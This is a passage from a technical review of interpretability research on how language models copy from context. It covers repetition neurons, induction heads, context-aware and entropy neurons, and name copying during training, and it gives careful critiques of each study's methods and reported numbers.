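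Hiraoka and Inui consider the two methods similarly effective at controlling repetition and recommend theirs as the simpler one. But the methods find neurons in different layers. Wang and colleagues' five are all in the first half of the model or just past the middle, while the largest group in the activation ranking is in the last layer. The filter may explain this difference. A last-layer neuron that raises the probability of "garden" probably does so for the first copy as well as the second, so the filter would remove it. Computing both rankings in the same model would show how much they overlap.

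### Rankings from single loops

The two 2024 studies averaged over many texts. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues tested how much a ranking depends on the particular loop. They studied Gemma 4 models, which often loop when asked for a long list. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for every remaining entry.

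They scored each neuron by its activation times the gradient of the repeated token's log probability. When they compared different loops produced by the same prompt, the lists of top 100 neurons overlapped by only about 10 percent on average in one model and 20 percent in another. Two random lists from a layer of 10,000 neurons would overlap by 1 percent, so the overlap is above chance, but the list from one loop is a poor predictor of the list from another.

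Lazaridis and colleagues therefore used the scores only to suggest candidates, and tested the edits on new prompts and random seeds. In the model E4B, zeroing three of the 430,080 neurons reduced loops from 18 to 2 in 96 texts. None of five random sets of three neurons from the same layer did as well. This is stronger evidence than the earlier studies provide that a few neurons are responsible for the loops, although four of the six new prompts were rewordings of prompts from the search.

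The one-neuron result generalized less well to new texts. Reversing the sign of a single neuron's output weights in the smallest model removed all 13 loops in the 128 texts used to choose the neuron. In 96 new texts, the number of loops fell only from 6 to 4, because the edit stopped 5 loops and caused 3 others.

Zeroing the three strongest neurons in one layer of that model left 4 of the 13 loops in place, and the list now got stuck on other constellations. This fits the idea that several neurons can sustain the same failure. A text that doesn't loop may still be incomplete. With the two-neuron edit that Lazaridis and colleagues preferred for this model, the share of required items that appeared in its lists fell from 80 to 70 percent.

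### Classifying patterns as Foo or Bar

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested what repetition neurons do when a model learns from demonstrations, which none of the experiments above shows. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 458,752 neurons. They found the repetition neurons as before, from 1,000 repetitive loops in text the model generated, and then zeroed them while the model classified short sequences.

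The tasks come from *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), by Crosbie and Shutova. In the simplest task, the model must distinguish letter strings that repeat a pair, like XHXH, from strings like ZEWF. Two others use strings like VDDD and XBVBX. The last two use pairs of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Doan and colleagues drew the word pairs that were meant to lack a pattern from several mismatched categories, so that they would not form one by accident.

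The labels are "Foo" for items with the pattern and "Bar" for the rest. A prompt might contain "Y K Y K: Foo" and "I Y P X: Bar" among its demonstrations and end with "U Z U Z:". Because the labels mean nothing here, the model has to work out from the demonstrations which one goes with a repeated pair.

Doan and colleagues measured recall separately for the two classes, as the share of pattern items that the model labels Foo and the share of other items that it labels Bar. They zeroed up to 250 repetition neurons at a time, taken from the first, middle or last fifth of the layers.

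Zeroing neurons in the early layers had almost no effect, and zeroing them in the middle layers lowered recall on pattern items by at most 7 percentage points. Zeroing them in the late layers had a large effect. The table shows the change in recall, in percentage points, with ten demonstrations, and includes the effect of removing the 3 percent of attention heads that behave most like induction heads.

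| Pattern | Late neurons off: pattern items | Late neurons off: other items | Heads off: pattern items | Heads off: other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XHXH | −43 | +22 | −77 | +15 |
| VDDD | −56 | +25 | −77 | +19 |
| XBVBX | −68 | +43 | −75 | +38 |
| Fruit, animal | −38 | +5 | −53 | +3 |
| Vegetable, vehicle | −59 | +21 | −63 | +18 |

Doan and colleagues say in their discussion that removing three heads is enough to cause a drop of about 75 points. They probably mean 31 heads, because the numbers they give match those in their table for 3 percent of the model's 1,024 heads. Removing the same number of random heads changed recall on pattern items by at most about 5 points.

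Doan and colleagues conclude that late repetition neurons and induction heads are critical for recognizing patterns. They also say that removing these neurons makes the model less biased towards detecting repetition, which would explain the better recall on other items.

### A lost pattern or a lost label

A simpler possible explanation is that the ablations made the model less likely to answer Foo, whatever the item. Foo is the label for the pattern in every prompt that Doan and colleagues print, so this would lower recall on pattern items and raise it on the others, as happened in all five tasks.

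For example, suppose a model answers Foo on 90 percent of pattern items and 40 percent of other items. An ablation then lowers the logit for Foo by the same amount on every item, and these shares fall to 30 and 5 percent. Recall drops by 60 points on pattern items and rises by 35 points on the others. The ablation has only moved the threshold for answering Foo. The model still distinguishes the two classes, since it remains more likely to answer Foo on pattern items.

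Overall accuracy is a better measure of the damage. The two classes are the same size, so the change in accuracy is the average of the two changes in recall. With the late neurons off, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 points, much less than the 38 to 68 points lost on pattern items. A shift in the switching point can also lower accuracy (by 12.5 points in the example), so even this loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model detects patterns less well.

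Three other results suggest that a shift towards Bar plays a large part. On strings like XBVBX, recall on the other items rose by 43 points, so it must have started at 57 percent or lower. Removing the heads lowered recall on pattern items by 75 points, so that must have started at 75 percent or higher. The intact model therefore already favoured Foo, and the ablations shifted it towards Bar.

Removing fewer heads had the opposite effect. With 1 percent of heads removed, about ten, recall on the three kinds of letter pattern changed by at most 5 points, but recall on the other strings fell by 38 to 47 points. Doan and colleagues call this effect modest, which is true only for the pattern items. The model now got many more random strings wrong, probably by answering Foo. Removing ten heads therefore seems to push the model towards Foo, while removing 31 pushes it towards Bar. If the heads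 simply detected patterns, there would be no reason for the direction to change.

The joint ablation supports the same conclusion. When Doan and colleagues removed 250 late neurons and 3 percent of heads together, recall on pattern items fell by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks, and by up to 96, leaving it close to zero. A model that could no longer detect patterns and chose randomly between the labels would still answer Foo about half the time, so a model that gets almost every pattern item wrong must be avoiding Foo.

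Some answers may have been neither Foo nor Bar. Doan and colleagues saw broken outputs when they removed more heads. Such answers count as wrong in both classes, so they would lower recall on pattern items but can't explain the rise in recall on the others.

Swapping the labels would separate the two explanations. If zeroing the neurons still hurts recall on pattern items when they are labeled Bar, the neurons matter for patterns. If it instead hurts recall on the items now labeled Foo, the neurons matter for the label. Comparing the logits of Foo and Bar would also help, because it would show whether pattern items still score higher than other items after the ablation, regardless of the threshold at which the model switches answers.

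A mixed result is also possible. The pattern items in a prompt resemble one another, while random strings have little in common, so a model could do well on pattern items by copying the label of the most similar demonstration. Without the components for copying labels, it might fall back on Bar.

### Repetition neurons and induction heads

Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a repeated structure and then activate the late repetition neurons, which make the model repeat it. Their main evidence is that ablating both together did more damage than ablating either alone.

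The extra damage from ablating both groups suggests that the heads and neurons contribute partly in parallel. If they formed a chain, with the heads acting only through the neurons, ablating either group completely would do all the damage, and ablating both would add nothing. A chain could still fit the result if each ablation removed only some of the components at its step, which is plausible with 250 neurons and 3 percent of heads.

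Hiraoka and Inui compared neurons and heads by layer. They called a head an induction head if, inside a loop, it put more than half its attention on earlier copies of the token that should come next. They also counted "self-finding" heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token. In "a b c d e c d e", an induction head at the last "e" attends to the "c" that followed the first "e", and a self-finding head attends to the first "e".

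In Gemma-2B, induction heads are most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18, so the heads could be feeding the neurons. In Pythia and Llama, the layer positions of the two did not align strongly. Layer positions can rule out the neurons feeding the heads, but they can't establish that one drives the other. A direct test would switch off the induction heads during a loop and record whether the repetition neurons become less active.

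The evidence about what the heads themselves do is better. When Crosbie and Shutova blocked only the attention pattern typical of induction heads, performance fell about as much as when they removed the heads entirely. This links the effect to finding and copying earlier tokens, the function Olsson and colleagues used to define these heads.

### Switching off only the middle layers

Doan and colleagues also tested the ablations on 100 looping texts. Zeroing late repetition neurons cut the number of loops by up to 40 percent. Removing 3 percent of induction heads also reduced it sharply, but removing more heads brought loops back. Both interventions damage few-shot classification, so the researchers recommend zeroing only the repetition neurons in the middle layers, which also reduced loops and had little effect on recall.

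They checked the proposal on sentiment classification and translation. With five demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.889 on the sentiment dataset SST-2. Zeroing the middle neurons raised the score to 0.896, zeroing the late ones lowered it to 0.857, and zeroing randomly chosen late neurons raised it to 0.901. In translation from Czech, German and Chinese into English, zeroing the middle neurons lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, by less than 1 point, while zeroing the late ones lowered it by 4 to 12 points.

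The damage from zeroing the late neurons is largely confined to this model. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, zeroing them changed BLEU by between −0.8 and +2.9 points and lowered five-shot F1 on SST-2 by at most 0.005. On these tasks, there is little reason to exclude the late layers from zeroing in those two models.

The translation results also don't show that the middle-layer edit reduces repetition. Doan and colleagues report the share of word pairs in the output that are distinct, which should rise if repetition falls. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell by only 0.003 to 0.005. Translations seldom loop, so there may have been little repetition to remove. The evidence that the edit reduces repetition comes from the 100 looping texts.

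### Loops and copied labels

Zeroing late repetition neurons lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on sentiment classification, while pruning copying neurons raised Llama-2 7B's. The two searches may find different neurons, but the selection method could also explain the difference. Ali and colleagues chose the layer and the number of neurons to prune by accuracy on vowel counting, so they would have passed over any set whose removal hurt that accuracy. Doan and colleagues made no such selection. The same neurons could therefore appear in both rankings but seem harmful to remove in one study and safe to remove in the other.

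Loops may also have more than one cause. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Mahaut and Franzon found two separate mechanisms behind repetition. One develops early in training and has no dedicated circuit. Attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks, and the model can loop even if nothing in the prompt encourages repetition. Neurons that are active in such loops need not take part in copying a label from a demonstration.

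The Foo and Bar tasks can't show whether repetition neurons cause copying errors. Both labels appear in the demonstrations, so answering Foo instead of Bar counts as a copying error whatever caused it. Vowel counting would be more informative, because the correct answer is never one of the demonstrated labels. If zeroing repetition neurons on those prompts lowered the probability of the copied digit relative to the correct one more than zeroing random neurons from the same layers did, that would link repetition loops to label copying.

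## Neurons that favour or restrain copying a stated fact

The prompt "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" contradicts what a language model learned in training. The model can copy the prompt and answer "Italy", or recall the fact and answer "France". With prompts that contradict training, unlike the vowel prompts, the user may want the model to copy, for instance if the prompt contains this morning's news. Some researchers have therefore searched for neurons that promote the stated answer, to strengthen them, and others have searched for neurons that suppress copying.

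### Building a conflict

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, built such prompts from ParaRel, a collection of simple facts. They first asked each model to complete a fact with no false statement in the prompt. They counted the model's answer as the recalled one even if it was wrong, because the test concerns what the model has stored. They then wrote three conflict prompts per fact, using the answers of the same type that the model gave the lowest probability. This produced about 10,000 prompts per model. They left out facts that the subject's name gives away, such as the location of Princeton University Press.

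An answer is "copied" if it matches the statement in the prompt, "recalled" if it matches the model's earlier answer, and "other" if it matches neither. The four models mostly copied. The subjects of recalled answers appeared more often in The Pile, a large collection of training text, than the subjects of copied answers, so a model seems harder to mislead about subjects that are common in its training text.

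The "other" class also includes some answers that come from memory. Given the statement that Harney County has its capital in Taiwan, Llama-3-8B answered "Burns", the real county seat. This counts as "other" because the model had earlier answered "Oregon".

Tighidet and colleagues could often predict from a model's activations whether it would copy or recall, with up to 87 percent accuracy in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They point out that this is only a correlation.

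### Scoring context-aware neurons

In *IRCAN*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) wanted models to copy more from the context, meaning the text supplied before the question. When they told LLaMA-2-7B that India had overtaken China as the most populous country, it still answered "China". They hypothesized that some feed-forward neurons specialize in processing the context, and called them context-aware neurons.

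To score a neuron, they run the model on the question alone and record the neuron's activation, v_q. They run it again with the context added and record the new activation, v_cq. Then, with the context still in the prompt, they move the neuron's activation step by step from the first value to the second and track the probability of y*, the answer that the context supports:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(n) = (v_{cq} - v_q)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P\big(y^* \mid v_q + \alpha\,(v_{cq} - v_q)\big)}{\partial v}\, d\alpha$$

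The score uses integrated gradients with 20 steps, as in the copying study by Ali and colleagues, but the baseline is the neuron's activation without the context instead of zero. It therefore measures only the effect of the change in activation that the context causes. If the context raises a neuron's activation from 0.5 to 1.5, and each unit of activation raises the probability of "Italy" by 0.04, the neuron scores 0.04. A neuron whose activation is 2.0 with and without the context scores 0, however much it raises that probability.

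Shi and colleagues' target, unlike the prediction shift, is the probability of the context's answer alone, so a neuron can score well on the Paris prompt even if it raises "France" as much as "Italy".

Next, they look for neurons that recur across prompts. They discard neurons below a threshold, list the 20 highest-scoring ones for each prompt, and count how many lists each neuron appears on. They keep between 1 and 16 of the neurons that appear most often. A neuron that only promotes the word "Italy" would appear on few lists, so this count favours neurons that act regardless of the stated fact.

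Finally, they multiply the weights of these neurons by a factor between 2 and 20, because the fault to correct here is that the model ignores the context. Removing the neurons would make sense if the fault were copying, as it is on the vowel prompts.

The score does not guarantee that strengthening a neuron will help. Suppose a neuron lowers the probability of "Italy", and the context reduces its activation from 2 to 1. Both factors in the formula are then negative, so the neuron gets a positive score. But it is still active, and multiplying its output weights by 7 would make it suppress "Italy" seven times as strongly. Shi and colleagues choose how many neurons to strengthen, and by how much, based on accuracy on half of the prompts, which should rule out the most harmful choices. They report results on the other half, but don't say whether they also excluded it when scoring the neurons.

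### What strengthening them changes

The study's clearest test of copying is MemoTrap, a set of instructions to end a proverb with an unusual word. In one prompt, the model must write a quote that begins "Long absent, soon" and ends with "returned" instead of the familiar "forgotten". The table shows how often each model gave the requested word and how often it gave the familiar one.

| Model | Requested word, before | After | Familiar word, before | After |
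|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 23.2% | 24.7% | 35.8% | 30.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 24.5% | 56.1% | 51.0% | 18.6% |
| Amber (7B) | 25.0% | 41.2% | 48.4% | 31.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.3% | 47.8% | 53.3% | 20.7% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 27.1% | 52.2% | 46.7% | 14.3% |

In LLaMA-2-7B, the requested word gained about as much as the familiar word lost, as expected if the neurons shift the model's reliance from memory toward the prompt. Gemma-2B hardly benefited. Its gain amounts to seven prompts if the test half contained 469, which fits the published percentages.

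Shi and colleagues compared their method of strengthening neurons with context-aware decoding, which runs the model with and without the context and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. Their method scored higher on MemoTrap in all five models, though by only 0.2 points in Gemma-2B. Combining the two methods scored higher still, reaching 61.8 percent in LLaMA-2-7B.

Shi and colleagues also used two sets of multiple-choice questions for which ChatGPT wrote passages supporting a wrong option. The model has to work out which option the passage supports, so copying a word is not enough. On the two-option set, strengthening neurons raised the share of cases in which LLaMA-2-7B-Chat followed the context from 55.0 to 76.1 percent. Stronger models gained little. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct went from 57.4 to 57.9 percent, and LLaMA-2-13B-Chat fell from 49.8 to 49.3 percent on the other set.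 On that set, rewording the question to ask for an opinion raised LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct from 39.9 to 60.2 percent, while strengthening neurons raised it to 42.7. Shi and colleagues suspect that inaccuracies in ChatGPT's passages made the right neurons harder to find.

As a control, they strengthened or zeroed the same number of random neurons. Averaged over ten repetitions, accuracy stayed close to that of the original model. Zeroing the context-aware neurons left accuracy far below that of the strengthened model. This supports the ranking, but random neurons are an easy comparison because most neurons have small activations on a given prompt, and multiplying a small activation by 7 does little. Random neurons with activations and weights similar to those of the context-aware neurons would make a stricter control.

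The identified neurons lie mostly in the top layers. Shi and colleagues tested how much the list depends on the prompt's wording by repeating the search with a different ending, such as "Answer:" instead of "The correct answer is". More than half of the top 300 neurons were the same. This overlap is far above chance, since two random lists of 300 from the 458,752 neurons in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct would share 0.2 neurons on average. However, the change in wording was small.

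Strengthening even so few neurons can weaken a model's other abilities. LLaMA-3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 50.7 to 36.9 percent, and LLaMA-2-13B's fell from 23.1 to 12.4 percent. Shi and colleagues say their method rarely affects general abilities, which is true of most of their comparisons but not these two. The mathematics prompts contained five worked examples, so the strengthened models may have copied from them. Comparing the wrong answers with the numbers in the examples would show whether strengthening context-aware neurons causes copying errors.

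### Useful context or any context

A neuron can score well because it helps the model use relevant evidence, or because it reacts to any text placed before the question. The Paris prompt contains only one statement, so it can't separate these possibilities. Later studies paired questions with several retrieved documents, some of them irrelevant.

*Where Does Robustness Live?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the scoring method from *IRCAN* separately to relevant and irrelevant documents. It found 7,380 candidate neurons for relevant documents and 7,036 for irrelevant ones, with 6,240 on both lists. Most candidates therefore respond to both kinds of document.

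They removed shared neurons from each group and located the rest in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The neurons specific to relevant documents are most common around layer 15 of 32. The shared neurons and those specific to irrelevant documents are concentrated in layers 29 to 31. Shi and colleagues had also found the context-aware neurons of LLaMA-3-8B mainly in the top layers, so many of those context-aware neurons may promote whatever the prompt contains.

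Results on retrieved documents are also less impressive. In *SCoNE*, Kim and Park (2026) used Shi and colleagues' method to find five neurons from 100 questions in HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. They multiplied these neurons' weights by 7 and tested the models on seven question sets. Average accuracy rose from 55.1 to 57.0 percent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct but barely changed in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct (about 54.8 and 54.7 percent).

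Some of Llama's gain came from something other than copying the answer. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 72.8 to 76.9 percent when a retrieved document contained the answer, and from 15.2 to 18.0 percent when none did. On the other two datasets that Kim and Park divided this way, accuracy fell slightly when no document contained the answer.

They propose a stricter selection that requires a neuron's score to be high and to vary between questions, which would exclude a neuron that reacts equally to all documents. Selecting neurons this way raised Llama's average accuracy to 58.9 percent, while five sets of random neurons, tested on three of the question sets, left accuracy almost unchanged.

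Even so, the selected neurons don't respond only to useful text. The most active of the five had an average activation of 6.85 with two helpful documents, 6.39 with one helpful and one irrelevant, and 5.89 with two irrelevant ones. Its activation falls by only 14 percent when irrelevant documents replace both helpful ones. Multiplying its weights by 7 amplifies its response to both kinds of document.

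The list also depends on the search prompts. With 500 or 1,000 questions instead of 100, only three of the five neurons stayed the same. Accuracy rose slightly with 500 questions and fell by 1.8 to 3 points with 1,000, so changing two neurons can undo much of the benefit.

### Entropy neurons

Another group of neurons may restrain copying by making a model less certain. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied last-layer neurons that mainly change the entropy, or spread, of the output probabilities and have little effect on which token ranks first. Earlier researchers had named these entropy neurons.

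Finding them requires no prompts and no target, only the model's weights. For a neuron with output weights v, Stolfo and colleagues calculate

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(v) = \mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t \cdot v}{\|u_t\|\,\|v\|}\right)$$

Here u_t holds the weights the model uses to compute the logit of token t, and the variance is calculated across the whole vocabulary. A neuron that promotes "Italy" and suppresses "France" affects tokens differently, which raises the variance. A neuron that affects all tokens alike, or hardly at all, has a variance near zero. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons with low variance but large output weights, because training penalizes large weights and should shrink useless ones.

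These neurons act through directions that the output layer nearly ignores. The final vector in GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in this space have almost no effect on any logit. The second selection measure is the share of a neuron's output weights, by length, that lies in such directions:

$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^{T} v\|}{\|v\|}$$

The columns of V₀ are the ignored directions. If v has length 5 and its part in those directions has length 4, ρ is 0.8.

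Writing to an ignored direction still affects the logits because layer normalization rescales the final vector to a standard size before the model computes them. Suppose the vector has length 3 and an entropy neuron adds 4 in an ignored direction at right angles to it. The length becomes 5, so after rescaling, the part that determines the logits is 3/5 as large as before. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 2.4, 1.2 and 0. The top token's probability falls from 87 to 72 percent, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

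Stolfo and colleagues checked this by ablating neurons while holding the rescaling factor fixed. In GPT-2 Small, LLaMA-2-7B and Phi-2, about 80 percent of the entropy neurons' effect depended on the change in that factor, compared with 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma models. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide further support in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They trained GPT-2 models to work without this rescaling and found that the same neurons became inactive.

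Selecting neurons by their weights gives a list that doesn't depend on the choice of prompts. The list is also fairly stable under further training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) describes a high overlap between the entropy neurons of base models and those of versions with additional training. But the selection criteria don't involve copying, so researchers need separate evidence that these neurons affect it.

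### Induction heads drive entropy neurons

The first evidence came from repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each shown twice in a row. During the second copy, the model could predict each token by repeating the first, and it became much more confident. Four of the six entropy neurons they examined changed their activation substantially.

They then capped individual neurons at their average activation in the first copy. Capping the strongest, neuron 2378 of the last layer, cut entropy by up to 70 percent. The neuron therefore makes the model much less certain of the repeated token. In ordinary text with repeated six-token phrases, the reduction was up to 20 percent.

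Induction heads promote the token that followed an earlier match. To test whether they drive this neuron, the researchers disabled heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token of the text. Disabling the strongest induction head lowered the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4, and also disabling two more brought it close to its level in the first copy. Induction heads affected five of the six neurons.

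The heads seem to pass on a general signal that text is repeating. Stolfo and colleagues replaced the strongest head's output with its average over many repeated passages, which removes information about the particular token. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8. Most of the influence is indirect and probably passes through later layers.

Caution about copying is useful because a repetition may not continue. For example, after "Mr. Smith", the next "Mr." may introduce someone else. Neuron 2378 makes correct predictions slightly worse and reduces the penalty for confident mistakes, which shows that it lowers the model's confidence in a copied token. However, the model can still give the same answer when it is less confident.

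### Do entropy neurons prevent copying?

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons change the answer itself. They used the conflict prompts from their 2024 study on Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B, GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B. They replaced the activation of each entropy neuron with its average over these prompts and checked whether the answer moved from one class to another. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of neurons of the same size.

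They selected very few neurons. In Phi-1.5, the set contains 12 of the 8,192 neurons in the last layer, or 0.15 percent. They give this share as 1.5 percent in one place, which should be 1.5 per thousand. Elsewhere they correctly state that it is below 2 per thousand.

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. If so, ablating them should turn recalled answers into copied ones. The table shows the percentage of "other" and recalled answers that became copies, with the average for random neurons in brackets.

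| Model | "Other" to copied | Recalled to copied |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.9) |
| GPT-2 | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.2) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.2 (0.6) |

The switch from "France" to "Italy" that motivates the test almost never happens. In Llama-3-8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, it is rarer with entropy neurons than with random ones. However, four models copy more often where they had given some other answer, while Mistral-7B shows the reverse pattern. Phi-1.5 is the only model in which both figures are above the control.

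Even in Phi-1.5, ablation barely changes the total amount of copying. It altered the class of 1.0 percent of all answers, including 3.6 percent of "other" answers and 0.5 percent each of copied and recalled answers, which implies that about 16 percent of answers were "other". If 70 percent were copied and 14 percent recalled, ablation would create copies on about 0.46 percent of prompts and remove them on 0.35 percent, a net increase of about one prompt in a thousand.

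The largest figure in the table may be based on very few answers. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2 percent of "other" answers became copies, 3.1 percent became recalled and 90.6 percent stayed as they were, which would match 2, 1 and 29 answers out of 32. There is also evidence against the effect being specific to copying, because in Phi-1.5, 1.1 percent of "other" answers became recalled, compared with 0.2 percent for random neurons.

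A more basic reason to expect small effects is that Tighidet and colleagues always took the most probable token, and shrinking all the logits by the same factor never changes which token that is. Any change in the answers must come from something else, such as the neurons' small direct effects on individual logits, which can decide the answer only when the top two tokens are nearly tied.

Sampling would give a different result, because the model would pick tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In the earlier example, rescaling lowered the top token's probability from 87 to 72 percent, so if that token were the copied answer, the model would give it less often. Entropy neurons could therefore restrain copying in sampled text and have almost no effect in this test. Recording the probabilities of "Italy" and "France" before and after ablation would reveal such an effect without sampling.

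Another weakness is that the replacement value is an average over the conflict prompts. Every conflict prompt repeats a sentence, so this average preserves most of a neuron's response to repetition. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over text that had not yet begun to repeat.

Tighidet and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to other values, including the median, the most common value and values up to three standard deviations from the average. In Phi-1.5, the share of answers that changed class stayed between 1.0 and 1.3 percent and always exceeded the result for at least 95 percent of the random sets. In Llama-3-8B, the share ranged from 0.1 percent with the median to 99.5 percent with an unusually high value. Forcing these neurons far from their normal activation can therefore disrupt nearly every answer, but the 99.5 percent figure combines all changes of class,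 so it doesn't indicate whether the model copied more or less.

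## Attention heads and groups of neurons that carry copying

The searches for copying neurons, repetition neurons and context-aware neurons all score neurons one at a time. The single neuron may be the wrong unit to study, because attention heads have to fetch the label and because several neurons can share a job. When they do, each may look unimportant when scored alone.

### Heads that copy false labels

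Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave early evidence for the role of attention heads in copying in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). They showed models demonstrations with correct or incorrect labels and decoded the answer each layer would have produced. In early layers, accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt. After a certain layer, the two diverged, and accuracy with incorrect labels kept falling. They identified heads in late layers that attend to the false labels and copy them, and removing these heads reduced the decline in accuracy.

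In vowel counting, by contrast, every demonstration is correct, and a label becomes wrong only when the model applies it to the new word. A head that copies labels regardless of whether they fit could cause errors in both settings.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of copying head. Suppose a model is about to repeat the word "waxwing", which it splits into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". A token induction head promotes only the next token, "w", while a concept induction head transfers the whole word at once.

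To find concept heads, the researchers built prompts with a string of random tokens followed by a name of several tokens. After a line break, the prompt repeats the random tokens and the name's first token, such as "w". In a second version, the first half contains different random tokens, so there is nothing to copy. The researchers patched a head's output at the last random token before the name from the first version into the second, and measured how much this raised the probability of the name's second token, such as "ax". A head that carried only the next token would have supplied "w", which is already in the prompt, so a rise for "ax" suggests that the head carried more of the word.

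The score for token heads uses random tokens instead of names and measures the effect on the next token. Of all the heads in the model, few ranked near the top on both this score and the concept-head score. Concept heads were mostly in early-to-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. To test whether heads also carry several arbitrary tokens at once, Feucht and colleagues measured the effect on the second of several random tokens. The largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names.

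They then mean-ablated each group while the model completed lists, such as ten foreign words followed by their English translations. In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms but not the copying of nonsense tokens. Removing token heads hurt the copying of nonsense tokens but not the other three tasks. The model could still copy English words when either group was removed, because it could use the other. The results were similar in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but less clear for token heads in Pythia-6.9B.

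With 32 token heads turned off, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly. For example, it changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension.

Either token heads or concept heads could therefore cause a copying error. A digit in a vowel prompt is a single token, so token heads are more likely to copy it, but both kinds of head could copy a label such as "sad". The separation between the two kinds was weaker for single-token words, which suggests that token heads can help with meaning when a word is one token. Ali and colleagues' check on induction heads after pruning probably missed many concept heads, because these attend to the end of a word rather than to the next token.

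### Name copying during training

A model can also copy the wrong name when a prompt contains two. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears once. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked how Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters handled this task over the course of training.

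At first the models chose between the two names at random. They then began to prefer the repeated name, "John", before learning to give the right one. In the smallest model, accuracy fell to 32 percent at training step 2,000, even though its general prediction error kept falling. Dahiya and Blondin examined nine more training runs, and accuracy fell below 50 percent in all of them, with an average low of 28 percent.

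To find the cause, they replaced the output of one head at a time at this low point. They kept the heads whose replacement raised both the probability of the right name and its lead over the higher-scoring of two wrong names, the repeated name and a name absent from the prompt. This left 21 of the smallest model's 144 heads. They ranked these heads on further prompts and fixed the final set before testing it on new names and sentences.

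Replacing a head's output with its output from another prompt might introduce another name, which could displace "John" without showing that the original output had promoted it. Dahiya and Blondin therefore used each head's average output over prompts that repeated no name, with many names in both orders. The replacement raised the logit of the correct name relative to the repeated one by 0.80 in the smallest model, 0.29 in the middle one and 0.38 in the largest. For comparison, the repeated name's logit had been 0.75 higher than the correct name's in the smallest model on a related set of prompts.

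The researchers had chosen the heads because replacing them helped, so some improvement on similar prompts was likely. A second test gives better evidence of copying. They changed only what these heads read at the first "John", substituting what the heads would have read if another name had been there. In every model, the heads' contribution moved away from "John" and towards the substituted name. The heads therefore transmit a particular name and do not just raise the logit of whatever appears twice.

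The recovery came partly from a different head, which lowers the logit of the repeated name in the fully trained model. At the low point in the 160-million-parameter model, less than 1 percent of this head's attention went to the repeated mention. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the head's final parameters into the early version of each of the three models. This change alone produced 35 to 68 percent of the improvement that the models achieved by the end of training.

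Wrong copying can therefore result from weak suppression of copying as well as from strong copying. A component that promotes copying errors in one version of a model may also prevent them in another. Replacing the smallest model's vectors at the second "John" with random ones raised its preference for the right name by 0.92 at the low point but lowered it by 4.13 at the end of training.

### Communities of neurons

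In November 2026, Shilov, Fel and colleagues searched for groups of neurons without first choosing a behaviour to explain (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*). They ran Llama-3.1-8B on about ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. Smaller additions included 50,000 quiz prompts with five demonstrations, but none of the additions targeted copying.

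For each prompt, they scored every neuron at the last token by

$$a_j = \left|\,h_j\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h_j}\,\right|$$

Here h_j is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the model's most probable next token. The score estimates how strongly the neuron affects that token, but because it is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether the neuron promotes or suppresses the token. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

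Shilov and colleagues next connected neurons that appeared together on these lists more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities at six levels of fineness. They excluded the last two layers and 17 neurons important on more than a fifth of prompts, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

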